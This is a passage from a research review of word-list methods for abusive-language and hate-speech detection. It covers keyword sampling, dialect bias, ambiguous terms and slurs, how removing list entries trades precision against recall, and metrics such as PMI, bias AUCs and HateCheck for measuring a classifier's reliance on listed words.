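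False alarms on harmless keyword use were most common with the Founta data and much rarer with the Davidson data. The Davidson data include 3,992 tweets that contain a listed word but that people judged harmless, so BERT had many examples of harmless use to learn from. Keyword sampling can therefore help with this kind of error if people label the sampled tweets. Lexicon labelling can't provide such examples because it would mark all 3,992 tweets as toxic.

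Keyword sampling hurt the detection of implicit abuse. BERT handled unfamiliar implicit abuse better after training on AbuseEval, which has many examples without listed words. This advantage doesn't show in the macro F1 scores because most of the abusive and offensive texts in the Davidson and Founta data contain a listed word. Comparisons on Davidson's implicit cases are unreliable because the dataset has only 49 abusive or offensive tweets without a listed word.

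### African American English

Some listed words are ordinary vocabulary in one community and insults in another, so a list's errors affect some communities more than others. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied this for African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not exclusive to them. They estimated the probability that each tweet was in the dialect, using a model built from the words in tweets and census data on where the tweets came from. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson data and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the Founta data.

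Classifiers trained on these labels were more likely to wrongly flag tweets in the dialect. Among tweets that the Davidson workers had not labelled offensive, the classifier classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (the kind associated with mostly white areas). With the Founta data, the corresponding rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. These rates are calculated as if the workers' labels were correct. If the workers too readily labelled tweets in the dialect offensive, the real gap could be wider.

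An experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that information about a tweet's dialect or its author's race affects whether annotators call it offensive. They showed 1,351 tweets to crowdworkers and asked whether each could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was prompted to think about the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was 42.5% with no extra information, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race. When the question was whether the tweet offended the workers themselves, only the prompt about race made a statistically significant difference, lowering the share from 26.9% to 18.0%. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more cautiously to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, all three groups judged the same tweets, so the difference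 must come from what the workers knew or felt they ought to say.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) examined the role of particular words more closely. They trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and applied it to tweets by people who mostly wrote in black-aligned or white-aligned language. Nearly every classifier flagged the black-aligned tweets more often. The one trained on the Davidson data labelled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets offensive and 4.9% hateful, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets.

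Davidson and colleagues then compared only tweets that contained the same word. For the n-word spelled with a final "a", the same classifier flagged more than 99% of the tweets in both groups, and it labelled the white-aligned ones "hateful" more often. The disparity for this word therefore comes almost entirely from how often people use it, since it appears in about 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. A gap sometimes remained for "bitch". Among tweets containing that word, the classifier trained on the Founta data labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned ones hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

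These two words are too rare to account for more than about a quarter of the overall gap. Across all tweets, the Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of the black-aligned group and 8.4% of the white-aligned group, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Other listed words probably contribute, and harmless features of the dialect may too. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that real differences in content could also play a part, because nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse. The model that identified the dialect may also have relied on some of the words that the classifiers associate with abuse.

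Keyword sampling probably made the problem worse. Davidson and colleagues explain that some Hatebase terms associated with African American English are much more common on Twitter than the rest of the list, so searching for all the terms brings in too many tweets in the dialect. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) identified two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets in the Founta data, one of them strongly associated with African American English.

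Annotators' views also affect the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. One response is to ask members of the communities concerned. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, uses 298 posts built around three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community answered questions about each post, including whether the slur was reclaimed and whom it targeted. The dataset keeps all their answers instead of combining them into one.

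The disparity persists in newer tests of deployed classifiers. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of Standard American English, and an "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. These averages include both harmless and abusive texts, so the ratios measure false positives less directly than Sap and colleagues' error rates do.

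### When offensive wording is the target

A word list may be nearly the right rule for finding offensive wording. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes OffensEval, a competition that used the OLID tweets and counted insults, threats and any profanity as offensive. Under that definition, a word list is correct to flag a swear word in a friendly message.

Yin and Zubiaga cite one entry in this competition as evidence that a list can compete with trained models. In *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, Pedersen (2020) marked a tweet as offensive if it contained any of 563 words. The list caught 128 of the 240 offensive test tweets and wrongly flagged 62 of the 620 others, for a macro F1 of 0.73. Pedersen's two trained classifiers, which used single words as features, scored 0.68 and 0.69. They wrongly flagged fewer tweets but caught only 80 and 88 of the offensive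 ones.

Calling the list "competitive" is generous, since it came 57th of 103 entries. The winning system, a version of BERT, scored 0.83. The list missed 47% of the offensive tweets even under a definition that favoured it. Pedersen had compiled it by keeping words that appeared in at least two of three sources. Two of those sources were frequent words from tweets that people had already labelled offensive or hateful, including the competition's own training data. AbuseEval contains the same tweets as OLID, divided the same way into offensive and non-offensive, so it allows a rough comparison with ready-made lists. By Yin and Zubiaga's counts, their combination of two such lists, Hatebase and No Swearing, would score only about 0.63 on the full dataset.

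On the Founta data, the same combination would score about 0.87 if the target were any offensive or abusive tweet. This is the best evidence for using a list, but it is partly circular because Founta's creators had used those two lists to find extra tweets. The case for a list also depends on people applying the definition consistently. Pedersen found that OLID annotators had marked some tweets with obvious swearing as not offensive and some innocuous ones, such as "Ouch!", as offensive.

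In *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), Pedersen reported that the competition's test labels were noisy. He suggested that the best systems, which scored above 90%, might have learned the training data very well without learning to identify offensive language in general.

The word list works less well for a moderator who is looking only for abuse. On AbuseEval, its precision falls from 72% to 37% and its recall from 32% to 26% when the target changes from offensive or abusive text to abuse alone.

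### Isolating the effect of the list

Keyword sampling is so common that these problems extend well beyond a few famous datasets. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 hate-speech datasets in 36 languages and found that the creators of 73 had selected texts by keyword or hashtag, the most common method. Others chose pages or users likely to attract or produce abuse, and the creators of 47 datasets combined several methods.

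Datasets differ in their platform, date, definitions and annotators as well as in how their creators chose the texts, so when keyword sampling correlates with poor performance, it is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from the list. A cleaner test would draw two samples from the same pool, one with a list and one without, and give both to the same annotators with the same instructions. Few of the audits above come close to this. Wiegand and colleagues deleted words from the classifier's input and Sap and colleagues changed what annotators knew, but neither team varied the list that selected the tweets.

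Another approach is to test existing classifiers on text that no word list has selected. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The researchers then tested classifiers available in 2024, including two small general-purpose language models. The classifiers' average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a collection of purpose-built test cases.

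Part of this drop occurs because hate is far rarer on Twitter than in academic datasets. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Its precision is 93% if 30% of the tweets are hateful, but about 17% if only 0.7% are, even though the classifier behaves the same way. Precision would therefore fall on random tweets whatever the classifier had learned. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a moderator.

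Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country rated most hateful. On average, 32.3% of them were offensive but not hateful. Many of the neutral tweets with high scores mentioned someone else's hate speech, such as one asking whether it was a political scientist who had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

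## What happens when ambiguous words are taken off the list

Taking an ambiguous word off a word list reduces false alarms, but it usually also makes the list miss some real abuse. An entry like "India" is easy to remove because hardly anyone uses it as an insult. For most ambiguous words, how worthwhile removal is depends on how often people use the word harmlessly, which varies a great deal between words and between forums.

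### Why a listed word can be harmless

Some words have several senses. Rye, Blackburn and Beverly (2020), in *Reading In-Between the Lines*, studied 1.68 million comments on Dissenter, a browser that lets people discuss any web page without the page owner's control. One of their measures of hate speech was a dictionary of 1,027 terms adapted from Hatebase, which included "queen" and "pig". They knew that these words were ambiguous, and gave "skank", which is both an insult and a style of dancing, as another example. They left the dictionary unchanged so that they could compare their results with those of earlier studies. Known faults can survive in a published list for this reason.

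Technical vocabulary causes the same problem in some communities. Programmers kill processes, dump data and delete dead code, so a moderator can reasonably take "kill" off the list for a programming forum but keep it for a general one.

Emphatic swearing, as in "I missed the damn bus", keeps the word's ordinary meaning but has no target. Whether a reclaimed slur is an insult depends on who is speaking and to whom, and a single message often doesn't reveal either. Group names such as "gay" and "black" are not insults, but HurtLex contains both, so a program that matches messages against it flags people for mentioning their own identity.

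Words can also gain a derogatory sense while keeping a harmless one, and Franzese and colleagues looked for such words. They merged nine word lists into 21,263 entries, of which 6,696 dictionary forms had a usable entry in Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers. At least 2,503 of these forms (37%) had both a neutral sense and one tagged as derogatory or offensive. The real number is probably higher, because the step that selected them also dropped very rare words, very common words and words with more than 30 definitions. A developer who removed every ambiguous term would therefore lose a large part of the list.

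Language models and manual checks then reduced the 2,503 words to 19 with a clear shift in meaning, including "snowflake", "pansy", "curry" and "karen". Together they have 73 neutral and 44 derogatory senses. Some became insults through metaphor, some are names or occupations that turned into stereotypes, and others, such as "retarded", began as neutral descriptions. The 19 are examples, not a full count. Only about 5% of the shifted words chosen by the two models matched in any pair of single runs, so Franzese and colleagues pooled ten runs of each. Their historical texts were newspapers, which seldom printed slurs, so the method found no words that had moved from offensive to harmless.

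A list therefore needs regular revision, both to add words and to remove them. Copies of the archived Hatebase list, for instance, will miss new insults. But adding a word like "karen" also flags text that mentions people with that name.

### Slurs on Reddit

The main purpose of slurs is to insult people, so they may be the safest words to keep on the list. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, tested this with three slurs, aimed at gay men, Black people and transgender people. They found 2.6 million Reddit comments from 2007 to 2019 that contained one of the three and selected 40,000 for people to label. Twenty annotators, chosen for their varied ethnicity, gender and sexuality, worked in pairs, and the researchers settled disagreements. Discarding 189 comments as noise left 39,811.

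| Category | Comments | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 51.6% | Insults to a person or group, sexualised uses, self-deprecation |
| Non-derogatory | 16,729 | 42.0% | Objections to the slur, quotations, discussion, memories of abuse, sarcasm |
| Homonym | 1,998 | 5.0% | An unrelated word with the same spelling |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 1.4% | Use by the target group for its own purposes |

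Labelling by word list would have mislabelled 48% of these comments. Most of the mislabelled comments would have been from people talking about a slur, for instance to object to it or to describe being called one, and few from people reclaiming it. About 59% of comments with the homophobic or the transphobic slur were derogatory, compared with 38% for the racial one. The transphobic slur accounted for 96% of the comments in which the word had an unrelated meaning, largely because car enthusiasts use the same word for a transmission.

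These rates don't show how common each use is in general, because Kurrek and colleagues deliberately sampled forums that support the target groups as well as hostile and general ones. A random sample would have contained too few of the rarer uses. Derogatory use dominated in the hostile forums and was uncommon in most of the supportive ones, while general forums were split roughly evenly. The same slur can therefore be a precise sign of abuse in one forum and a poor one in another, so a single decision to keep it on the list or remove it will be wrong for some forums.

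The count of reclaimed uses is probably too low. The two annotators had disagreed about 68% of the comments that ended up in this category, compared with 9% of the derogatory ones. The researchers also reread 100 comments labelled derogatory from a forum where transgender people post satire, this time with the whole thread and the poster's history, and changed 44 of the labels. They also searched for the racial slur only in its "-er" spelling, and reclaimed uses may more often end in "-a".

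### Swearing on Twitter

Ordinary swear words are harmless even more often. In *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?*, Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020) matched the 349 words of the No Swearing dictionary against the OLID tweets. They first removed by hand "ho", which was usually short for "how", and "hard on", which matched phrases like "working hard on this". The remaining words occurred 1,511 times in 1,320 tweets. Two of the three researchers judged whether each use was meant to insult or abuse someone, and the third settled disagreements. They found 620 abusive uses and 891 non-abusive ones (59%). Most of the non-abusive uses were for emphasis or to let off steam.

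The table gives the shares for some of the most common words, with the number of uses worked out from the published percentages.

| Word | Uses | Not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| damn | 58 | 81% |
| fucking | 145 | 71% |
| hell | 76 | 70% |
| shit | 361 | 66% |
| fuck | 182 | 64% |
| ass | 179 | 60% |
| bitch | 98 | 37% |
| bullshit | 55 | 18% |
| asshole | 21 | 10% |

Removing the first six words, each of which is harmless more often than not, would raise the share of matches that are abusive from 41% to 56%. But the list would also miss 335 of the 620 abusive uses it had caught, which is more than half. The words that cause most of the false alarms are also the most common swear words, and people use those for abuse too. In a 2014 study that Pamungkas and colleagues cite, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that only seven words made up about 90% of all swearing on Twitter, so the decision to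 keep or remove a few words will determine most of what a list of swear words matches.

Pamungkas and colleagues also tested how well the swear word alone predicts whether its use is harmless. A classifier given only the swear word labelled 67.5% of the uses correctly, compared with 59% for calling every use harmless. BERT, given the whole tweet, labelled 104 of 149 test uses correctly, or 70%. That is a small gain, but the training set was small and the test set even smaller. People could do better with the same tweets, since the first two annotators agreed on 86% of the uses.

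Another option is to keep the word and judge how someone is using it. In *Investigating the role of swear words in abusive language detection tasks*, Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2022) enlarged the collection to 2,577 uses and trained a model to predict whether a swear word was abusive in its context. Adding this prediction as a feature improved abuse classifiers' results on several benchmark datasets.

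### Removing one term from the example list

In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, the list matches 600 of the 1,000 abusive comments and 400 of the harmless ones. Suppose that one ambiguous term is the only listed word in 300 of these matches, 60 of them abusive and 240 harmless. Without the term, the list matches 540 abusive and 160 harmless comments:

precision = 540 / 700 = 77%

recall = 540 / 1,000 = 54%

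Both were 60% before. The number of wrong labels falls from 800 to 620, because the removal corrects 240 labels and makes 60 correct ones wrong. In general, removing a term reduces the number of wrong labels if more than half of the comments matched by that term alone are harmless. Comments that also contain another listed term keep their label, so they don't affect the total.

The F1 score sets a stricter condition. It can be written as

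F1 = 2 × abusive comments matched / (all comments matched + all abusive comments).

F1 rises from 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.60 to 1,080 / 1,700 = 0.64. The formula implies that removing a term raises F1 only if the term's own precision is below half the list's current F1. In the example, that threshold is 30% and the term's precision is 20%. Removing a word with the same record as "shit" in the Twitter sample, where 34% of uses were abusive, would make the labels more accurate overall but lower their F1. Which result matters more depends on whether the developer is more worried about false alarms or missed abuse.

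### Relabelling as harmless or leaving out

Deleting the term from the list relabels all 300 comments as harmless, including the 60 abusive ones. The 60 mislabelled comments are a small share of the 9,300 now labelled harmless, but they all contain the same term, and errors tied to one word don't average out with more data.

A classifier trained on the new labels may therefore learn something false about the term. Of the 300 comments in which it is the only listed word, 20% are abusive, twice the rate for all 10,000 comments, so the term is weak evidence of abuse. The full list labels all 300 as toxic, and the shortened list labels none of them as toxic. The shortened list comes closer to the true rate, but its labels for these comments still don't reflect the link between the term and abuse.

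The developer can instead abstain, as the film-review rule did in Lang and colleagues' experiment, by leaving these comments unlabelled and out of training. The developer can also have people read and label the 300 comments.

| Treatment of the 300 comments | Training comments | Wrong labels | Abusive comments labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the term on the list | 10,000 | 800 | 400 |
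| Relabel as harmless | 10,000 | 620 | 460 |
| Leave out of training | 9,700 | 560 | 400 |
| Have people label them | 10,000 | 560 | 400 |

Abstaining avoids the 60 new errors, but it leaves the classifier with no examples of how people use the term. When comments containing the term appear after deployment, a bag-of-words classifier would classify them by their other words, because it normally gives no weight to a word it has never seen. A pretrained language model already associates the term with words of similar meaning. If those words are still on the list, the model may keep flagging the harmless uses that the developer wanted to protect.

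Suppose 300 comments contain the term and no other listed word, and another 50 contain it with a listed word that gets them labelled toxic. If the developer leaves out only the 300, every remaining training comment with the term is labelled toxic, and the classifier could learn that the term is a sure sign of abuse. Abstaining properly means leaving out all 350. The same comments should stay in the test data, with human labels, so that the developer can check how the classifier handles the term.

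For a word like "India", relabelling is the better choice, since nearly all the new labels will be right and the classifier gets examples of normal use. Abstaining makes more sense for a term with a substantial mix of abusive and harmless uses. A developer can estimate the mix by reading a small random sample of the matches. If 20% of the matches are abusive, a sample of 100 will usually give a figure within eight percentage points of that.

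### What a frequency filter does to HurtLex

The figures above are calculated from an invented example. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports measured results for a longer and a shorter list, using the strict version of HurtLex and English test cases from HateCheck. The shorter list leaves out words that occur more than about 630 times per million words of ordinary English, such as "people". The harmless test cases resemble hate speech on the surface, for instance because they quote it or name a group. The hateful ones contain no slurs, profanity or open insults.

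| List | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| With the common words | 70.2% | 45.7% |
| Without them | 52.7% | 60.7% |

Removing the common words stopped the list from flagging about 170 of the 973 harmless cases and about 21 of the roughly 140 hateful ones. Because the two groups differ so much in size, percentages are a fairer guide than counts. The average of the share of harmless cases left alone and the share of hateful cases caught is 0.42 for the longer list and 0.43 for the shorter one, where guessing would give 0.5. Removing the words changed which errors the list made but barely affected how well it told hateful text from harmless text.

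One reason is that the longer list caught some hate by accident. A hateful sentence about a group may well contain the word "people", but so may a sentence defending that group. Frequency is also a poor guide to ambiguity. The filter left "gay" and "black" on the list, and these group names produced many of the correct matches and many of the false alarms.

HateCheck's cases are deliberately difficult, so a list would do better on ordinary comments, where much of the abuse contains an obvious insult. The comparison also covers only the matching rule. Nobody used either list to label training data, so the results don't show how changing the list would affect a classifier trained on its labels. The classifier's errors would shift in the same way if it copied the list, but they might not if it learned from the surrounding text.

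### Technical words in software projects

Toxicity detectors can misread a word even when its harmless sense is obvious, as programmers' messages show. In *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) labelled 6,533 comments from code reviews, in which developers check each other's changes, and 4,140 chat messages, then ran five detectors on them. Most of the detectors misread technical uses of words such as "kill", "die", "garbage", "junk" and "naked" (a "naked pointer" is a programming term). They also tended to flag any message containing "stupid" or "dumb", although developers often use these words about themselves, as in "Maybe a stupid question".

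One of the five, a tool Raman and colleagues built for software projects, already replaced technical words with neutral filler before measuring how polite a message was. It combined the result with a score from Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service. On the code reviews, its precision was 0.35 and its recall 0.86, compared with 0.40 and 0.76 for Perspective alone. Replacing the words therefore didn't produce a tool with fewer false alarms. This is only weak evidence against the method, because the Perspective score still came from the original text.

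Sarker and colleagues warn that replacing or excluding ambiguous words can also lead to missed abuse. Their data included "go kill yourself", a wish that a whole country would "go and die", and a remark calling someone's code garbage. A list without "kill" would miss the first, which contains no other word likely to be listed. Adding whole phrases to the list would catch some of this abuse, but only in wordings that somebody had thought of.

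The researchers also retrained two of the detectors on messages that people had labelled. On the code reviews, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.88 for one detector and from 0.37 to 0.73 for the other. This improvement came from human labels on the right kind of text, with the technical words left in, so it is not evidence that training on labels from a shorter word list would have the same effect.

*ToxiSpanSE* (Sarker, Sultana and colleagues, 2023), a later study in the same field, compared a word list with trained models at finding the toxic words in code-review comments. Annotators first marked these words in 3,757 toxic comments. In sentences that contained toxic words, a list of 167 terms reached an average precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.67. RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, reached 0.87 and 0.93 after training on the human annotations.

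The list did slightly better on sentences without toxic words, correctly leaving 95% unmarked, compared with 92% for RoBERTa, whose developers had set a low cut-off to catch more toxic words. The list stayed the same throughout, so the study doesn't measure the effect of removing entries. RoBERTa's remaining false alarms included familiar ones, such as a reviewer's use of "stupid" about their own work and "WTF" as the name of a software library.

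## Measuring how far a trained classifier relies on listed words

A classifier trained on lexicon labels may learn to flag the listed words, learn from the surrounding text, or do both, and its overall accuracy doesn't show which. Several tests can help distinguish these cases. Most need only the classifier's scores, so they also work on commercial systems whose training data are secret.

### Error rates in the four cells

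The most direct test takes comments with human labels, sorts them by whether they are abusive and whether they contain a listed word, and compares the classifier with the bare list in each cell. Suppose a trained classifier gives these results on the running example of 10,000 comments:

| Comments | Number | Classifier flags | List flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive, listed word | 600 | 570 (95%) | 100% |
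| Abusive, no listed word | 400 | 100 (25%) | 0% |
| Harmless, listed word | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100% |
| Harmless, no listed word | 8,600 | 86 (1%) | 0% |

The classifier's accuracy is 93.4%, barely above the list's 92%, because its decisions depend heavily on the listed words. Among harmless comments, the classifier flags those with a listed word at a rate 59 percentage points higher than those without one, and among abusive comments the difference is 70 points. Both differences would be 100 points for a classifier that copied the list and zero for a perfect detector. As a single summary measure, the classifier gives the list's answer on 540 (67.5%) of the 800 comments where the list and the human labels disagree (240 false alarms and 300 misses).

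These figures should be reported with the miss rate, because a classifier that flags nothing has differences of zero, like a perfect detector, and agrees with the list on half of the 800 disputed comments. The comparison also can't show that the listed word causes the errors, because harmless comments with swear words may be heated in other ways. Some cells may have too few examples to use, as with implicit abuse in the Davidson data.

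### How strongly a word predicts a label

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more common a word is in toxic text than in text generally:

PMI(word, toxic) = log₂ [ P(word | toxic) / P(word) ].

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is zero if the two are unrelated. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, counted group names in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, which gives a PMI of log₂(3/0.5), or about 2.6. "Queer" appeared in 0.3% of the toxic comments and 0.06% of all comments, for a PMI of about 2.3.

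PMI exaggerates the importance of rare words. A word that occurs once, in a toxic comment, gets the highest possible value. Local mutual information (LMI) corrects for this by multiplying PMI by how often the word and the label occur together:

LMI(word, toxic) = P(word, toxic) × PMI(word, toxic).

About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic, so "gay" has an LMI of 0.03 × 0.096 × 2.6, or roughly 0.0074. The LMI of "queer" is about 0.0007, a tenth as large, although the two words have similar PMIs.

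Neither measure can find the bad entries on a list if the labels come from that list. Every text with a listed word is then labelled toxic, so every entry has the same PMI, log₂ [1 / P(toxic)]. In the running example, where the list marks a tenth of the comments as toxic, the PMI is 3.3 for both a slur and "India". LMI then ranks the entries only by frequency. To separate the bad entries from the good ones, a developer needs human labels for at least a sample of the texts.

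PMI describes the data, but it can also be calculated on a classifier's output by replacing "toxic" with "flagged". *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the machine-written texts that Perspective scored above 0.5 and in 0.7% of all the texts, a PMI of about 2.6. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged texts and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. A high PMI can therefore reflect both real abuse and the classifier's mistakes.

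### Sentences that differ only in a group name

In real comments, a word's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the words around it. Dixon and colleagues isolated it by writing sentence templates and inserting about 50 group names into each. Whichever name is inserted, "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless and "___ people are gross and universally terrible" is toxic. The resulting set has 77,000 examples, half of them toxic.

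They summarised the results with two sums over the group names t:

False-positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False-negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR is the false-positive rate on the whole set, and FPRₜ is the rate on sentences containing the name t. FNR and FNRₜ are the same for false negatives. If three names have false-positive rates of 10%, 10% and 40%, and the overall rate is 20%, the absolute differences from the overall rate add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4.

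Dixon and colleagues trained a neural network on 127,820 of the Wikipedia comments. It reached an AUC of 0.960 on ordinary held-out comments but gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". Its false-positive equality difference, which sums the gaps between the overall false-positive rate and the rate for each of 50 identity terms, was 74.13. Balancing the training data lowered it. Each gap is at most 1, so the sum for one model can't exceed 50. The published figure presumably adds up the ten training runs, which would make the average gap about 0.15 per term.

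The sums depend on the cut-off for flagging a text, and they measure only whether error rates are the same for every name. A classifier that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero and a miss rate of 100% for every name, so both sums are zero.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) avoids the need for a score cut-off by using AUCs. It compares comments that mention a group (the subgroup) with the remaining comments (the background). Its measures were designed for group names but also suit word lists well. If the subgroup is all comments with a listed word, each AUC compares two of the four cells (toxic or non-toxic, with or without a listed word), and we know in advance what value a classifier that only copied the list would get.

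| Measure | Chance that this kind of comment... | ...scores above this kind | Copy of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Abusive, listed word | Harmless, listed word | 0.5 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Abusive, no listed word | Harmless, listed word | 0 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Abusive, listed word | Harmless, no listed word | 1 |

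Suppose a classifier scores two harmless comments with a listed word at 0.65 and 0.75, and two abusive ones at 0.8 and 0.9. It scores two harmless comments without a listed word at 0.1 and 0.2, and two abusive ones at 0.6 and 0.7. The subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1. The BPSN AUC, which compares abusive comments without a listed word to harmless comments with one, is only 0.25, because one of the four pairs is in the right order (0.7 against 0.65). The overall AUC is 13/16, or 0.81, which hides how poorly the classifier ranks those four pairs.

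Borkan and colleagues found this pattern in the first version of Perspective's toxicity model. On the template sentences, "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. The model could separate toxic sentences containing the word from harmless ones containing it, but it often scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other groups. A later version, trained on more balanced data, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91 for the word.

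They also proposed the average equality gap, which compares comments of the same class. For abusive comments, it is 0.5 minus the chance that a background comment scores above a subgroup comment. In the small example it is 0.5, because both abusive comments with a listed word score higher than both without one. This measure detects shifts too small to put any harmless comment above an abusive one. It can miss a subgroup whose scores are more spread out but have the same average.

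Template sentences are short and simple, so results on them may not match results on real text. Borkan and colleagues therefore collected 1.8 million real comments with human toxicity labels and had people mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them. Both versions of the Perspective model showed more bias on the real comments than on the templates, although the worst-affected groups were much the same. The people marking the comments could also recognise a mention such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for group names would miss.

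### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built HateCheck, a suite of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. They began with 59 candidate tests from earlier research and from interviews with 21 staff at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. They kept 29 for which a single English text could have an undisputed label. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

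Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences. Four cover derogatory statements, including implicit ones, and two cover threats. Others cover hate expressed with slurs, with profanity, through pronouns ("I have met many ___ and I hate every single one of them"), through negation, or as a question or an opinion. The last five of the eighteen use disguised spellings. The other eleven tests contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants".

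Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 cases, averaging about nine words. They produced 3,495 of these from 460 templates, most of which cover the same seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on all but 22 cases. The researchers removed those and every other case from the same templates, 173 in total, which left 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless cases.

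They ran four classifiers on the suite in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were versions of BERT trained on the Davidson and Founta data, with every label except "hateful" merged into "non-hateful". The other two were commercial products: Perspective's "identity attack" score and SiftNinja, from the moderation company Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases that each classified correctly.

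| Test | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other meanings of a slur's spelling | 30 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 33.3 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless profanity | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No ___ deserves to die") | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral statements about a group | 126 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
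| Positive statements about a group | 189 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Objections that quote hate | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Objections that refer to hate | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Abuse of objects | 65 | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| Abuse of individuals | 65 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 |
| Abuse of other groups, such as professions | 62 | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 98.4 |
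| **All harmless cases** | 1,165 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| **All hateful cases** | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja scored best on harmless text only because it flagged so little. It caught 9% of the hateful cases, and its two overall figures average 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that all four classifiers were too sensitive to particular words, above all slurs, and the results for individual slurs support this. On reclaimed uses of the n-word spelled with a final "a", BERT trained on the Davidson data was right 89.5% of the time and the other three classifiers were always wrong. On reclaimed uses of two slurs for gay men, no classifier got more than 6.2% right. On reclaimed uses of "bitch", all four scored between 73% and 100%. A classifier that could recognise reclaimed use would be unlikely to vary so much from word to word. Because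 of this variation, an average across slurs depends heavily on which slurs the test includes.

The near-perfect scores on harmless profanity, such as "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here", are weaker evidence of understanding. Most of the Davidson tweets are offensive but not hateful, and merging the labels put them in the "non-hateful" class, so BERT learned to classify such language as non-hateful. If BERT had been trained on labels from a lexicon that included swear words, it would have learned the opposite. Perspective's identity-attack score is also meant to detect attacks on groups, not swearing.

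The two versions of BERT had almost the same macro F1 on held-out tweets from their own datasets, 0.708 and 0.703, but very different scores on neutral statements about a group. HateCheck can reveal such differences but not explain them, because it tests only a classifier's output. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one specific weakness. The cases are artificial, they leave out the earlier conversation, and their proportions don't indicate how often each kind of text occurs online.

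### Newer models on HateCheck

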